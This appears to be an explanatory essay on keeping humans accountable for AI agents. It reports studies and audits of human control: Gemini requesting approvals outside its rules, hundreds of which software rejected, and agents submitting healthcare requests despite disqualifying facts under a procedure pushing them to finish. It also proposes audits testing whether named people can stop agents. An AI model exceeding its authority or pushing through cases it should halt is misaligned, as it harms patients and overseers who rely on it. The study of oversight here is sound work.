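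Whether a reviewer can decide correctly depends on the information they receive. The study compared two versions of a project whose 26 Word documents had identical text. A separate data file showed that the supplier had passed its background check in one version but not in the other, so the correct decisions differed. A reviewer who read only the Word documents could not have got both decisions right. If a company gave its reviewer only those documents, whoever chose them would be responsible for the failure.

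Limits on authority also had to come from software outside the models. Gemini submitted 864 requests for permission to approve projects with conditions, and the system rejected 466 of them because they fell outside the rules.

*The Last Human Gate* leaves accountability with the organisation, whose policy owners must approve each version of the rules and any exceptions. An investigator could therefore start with the policy owner if a failure came from a missing rule, and with whoever accepted the model for the job if the model misapplied a rule.

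Automating most cases may save less work than managers expect. If the 20 percent of cases that still go to people used to take twice the average time, they made up 40 percent of the original work. If each now takes 50 percent longer because someone has to reconstruct what the software did, they take up 60 percent of the original work. The study calculates that an invented organisation of 140 reviewers would need between 44 and 169 staff if 20 percent of cases went to people, depending on the assumptions about exceptions, corrections and upkeep.

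### Where written governance helped and where it did not

An easier option is to give agents better instructions. Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested this in *When Agent Governance Helps* on CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare tasks. In prior authorisation tasks, an agent prepares a doctor's request for an insurer to approve treatment. In utilisation management, it handles such requests for the insurer. In care management, it works with a simulated patient on a care plan.

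A general procedure of about 5,200 characters came before each task. It described how the agent should work and which kinds of decision the agent must not make alone. A second version added a description of what the finished work should contain in that particular case, based on that case's own policy and published standards. The figures below are for Claude Opus 4.8, with 25 tasks in each field and one attempt at each task.

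| Field | No added instructions | General procedure | Procedure and case-specific description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| Utilisation management | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Care management | 40% | 56% | 40% |

(The 39 percent is an average over five attempts. The care-management figures are not strictly comparable, because the patient simulator changed and the 40 percent without instructions comes from a public leaderboard.)

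Tuning may explain part of the large gain in prior authorisation, since Johnson and Naimi refined the case descriptions after seeing failures on the same 25 tasks. When they removed the case-specific facts and kept the general advice, the agent still succeeded on 48 percent of the tasks, twice its rate without instructions.

The general procedure did not help every model. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of 25 prior-authorisation tasks with or without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on prior authorisation, from 12 to 32 percent, but its average score in utilisation management fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, got worse at prior authorisation. With a single sentence telling it to reread every change and confirm that the system had saved it, its successes rose from 2 to 4 out of 20, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

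Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure competes with the task for a model's limited capacity. They regard this as a hypothesis, and their samples are too small to settle it.

One failure came partly from the procedure. In some cases a tool recommended submitting a request although the file contained a disqualifying fact. One model always overruled the tool, and another always followed it. The procedure's instruction to "drive the case to its correct terminal status" encouraged agents to submit. Johnson and Naimi rewrote the passage so that refusing, waiting and asking a person counted as equally complete outcomes, and the model then passed the most stubborn of these cases. After a real failure of this kind, an investigator should look at who wrote the instructions as well as who supplied the model.

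In their experiment, Johnson and Naimi tested only text in a prompt. Their wider framework also includes human approval gates, enforced policies and audit records, which they did not test. A manager therefore can't use these results to claim that a written procedure puts anyone in control. They advise keeping people in charge of decisions such as overriding a clinical recommendation, however capable the model is.

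### An audit in two passes

Under any arrangement, a company names people who are supposed to have control. Jarmak proposes a two-pass audit to check whether they have it.

The first pass tests what each person can do. The auditor picks a real type of action and asks someone named as accountable to reject it, narrow it, stop it halfway and reverse it. That person must use their own account, since a demonstration by an administrator would prove only that the administrator has control. The auditor also records what information the person cannot see, which tools they lack, and the moment after which stepping in no longer helps.

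At the shop, the test lead answers for the quality agent's checks. The auditor might ask the test lead to stop a release that contains a planted payment fault. Suppose the test lead can mark the release as failed, but only the head of the product can halt it, and customers receive the new version ten minutes later. The test lead then has a duty to stop the faulty release but no power to do so.

Jarmak gives the company two ways to put responsibility and the power to act on it in the same role. It can give the test lead a working stop button, the relevant logs and enough time, without adding permissions that the job doesn't need. Or it can move the responsibility to the head of the product, who already has the power to stop the release.

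The second pass compares the real arrangement with what people believe about it. The auditor interviews users, operators, reviewers and owners separately, asking what the agent may change, what happens after somebody rejects its work, who could stop it, and what happens if that person is on holiday. The auditor then compares their answers with the written policy and with records of what the system did.

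An engineer might believe that rejecting a change blocks it, while the operations team treats a rejection as advice. Each would assume the other was protecting customers. The first pass could miss this if the stop button works but nobody thinks it is their job to press it.

Jarmak takes the interview method from research by Suryana and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and found gaps between what users expected and what the cars did. The research supports asking such questions, but it concerns driving, and Jarmak acknowledges that no strong evidence yet supports the audit in software organisations. The audit lists specific faults and gives no overall score, which is sensible because a good average could hide the one person who cannot stop anything.

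The first pass needs repeating whenever permissions or recovery procedures change, and the second whenever the staff, interface or working rules change. In a company that updates its agents every few weeks, this could become a substantial job of its own.

### Whether shared ownership lets individuals escape

One objection to moving responsibility from single decisions to batches and systems is that everyone can say they followed the process if nobody answers for the individual change. The engineer can point to the sampling plan and the batch owner to the accepted rate of faults, while the company pays the damages from its general funds. People who were careless lose nothing and may be careless again.

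The objection is strongest when the only owner is "the organisation". A company can pay compensation, but it cannot explain why someone set the limit for automatic refunds at €50 rather than €500. Jarmak warns against spreading responsibility so widely that nobody in any role answers for an action they could have stopped.

A named system owner, like an executive, answers for the controls rather than for each of the week's 450 changes. The controls consist of a few decisions that change slowly: how many changes the shop samples, which ones it always checks, what the agents may do without asking, and what makes the system stop. If the late-payment fault got through because the shop sampled its payment code instead of checking all of it, the owner has to defend that choice. The owner can't use not having seen the change as an excuse, because their job was to decide which changes somebody would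 see.

This reply is convincing for failures caused by the design of the controls, but it does not cover an employee who hides a fault or invents a test result. Individual duties therefore have to remain alongside the owner's, and they should match what each person can do. The engineer, for example, still answers for the 50 changes in the sample but not for the 400 outside it.

The reply also depends on whether the owner can change the controls. If a company names a system owner who cannot reduce the number of changes, pay for more checks or stop a release, it has only moved the moral crumple zone from the engineer to a manager. The system owner should therefore be the first person the auditor asks to stop something.
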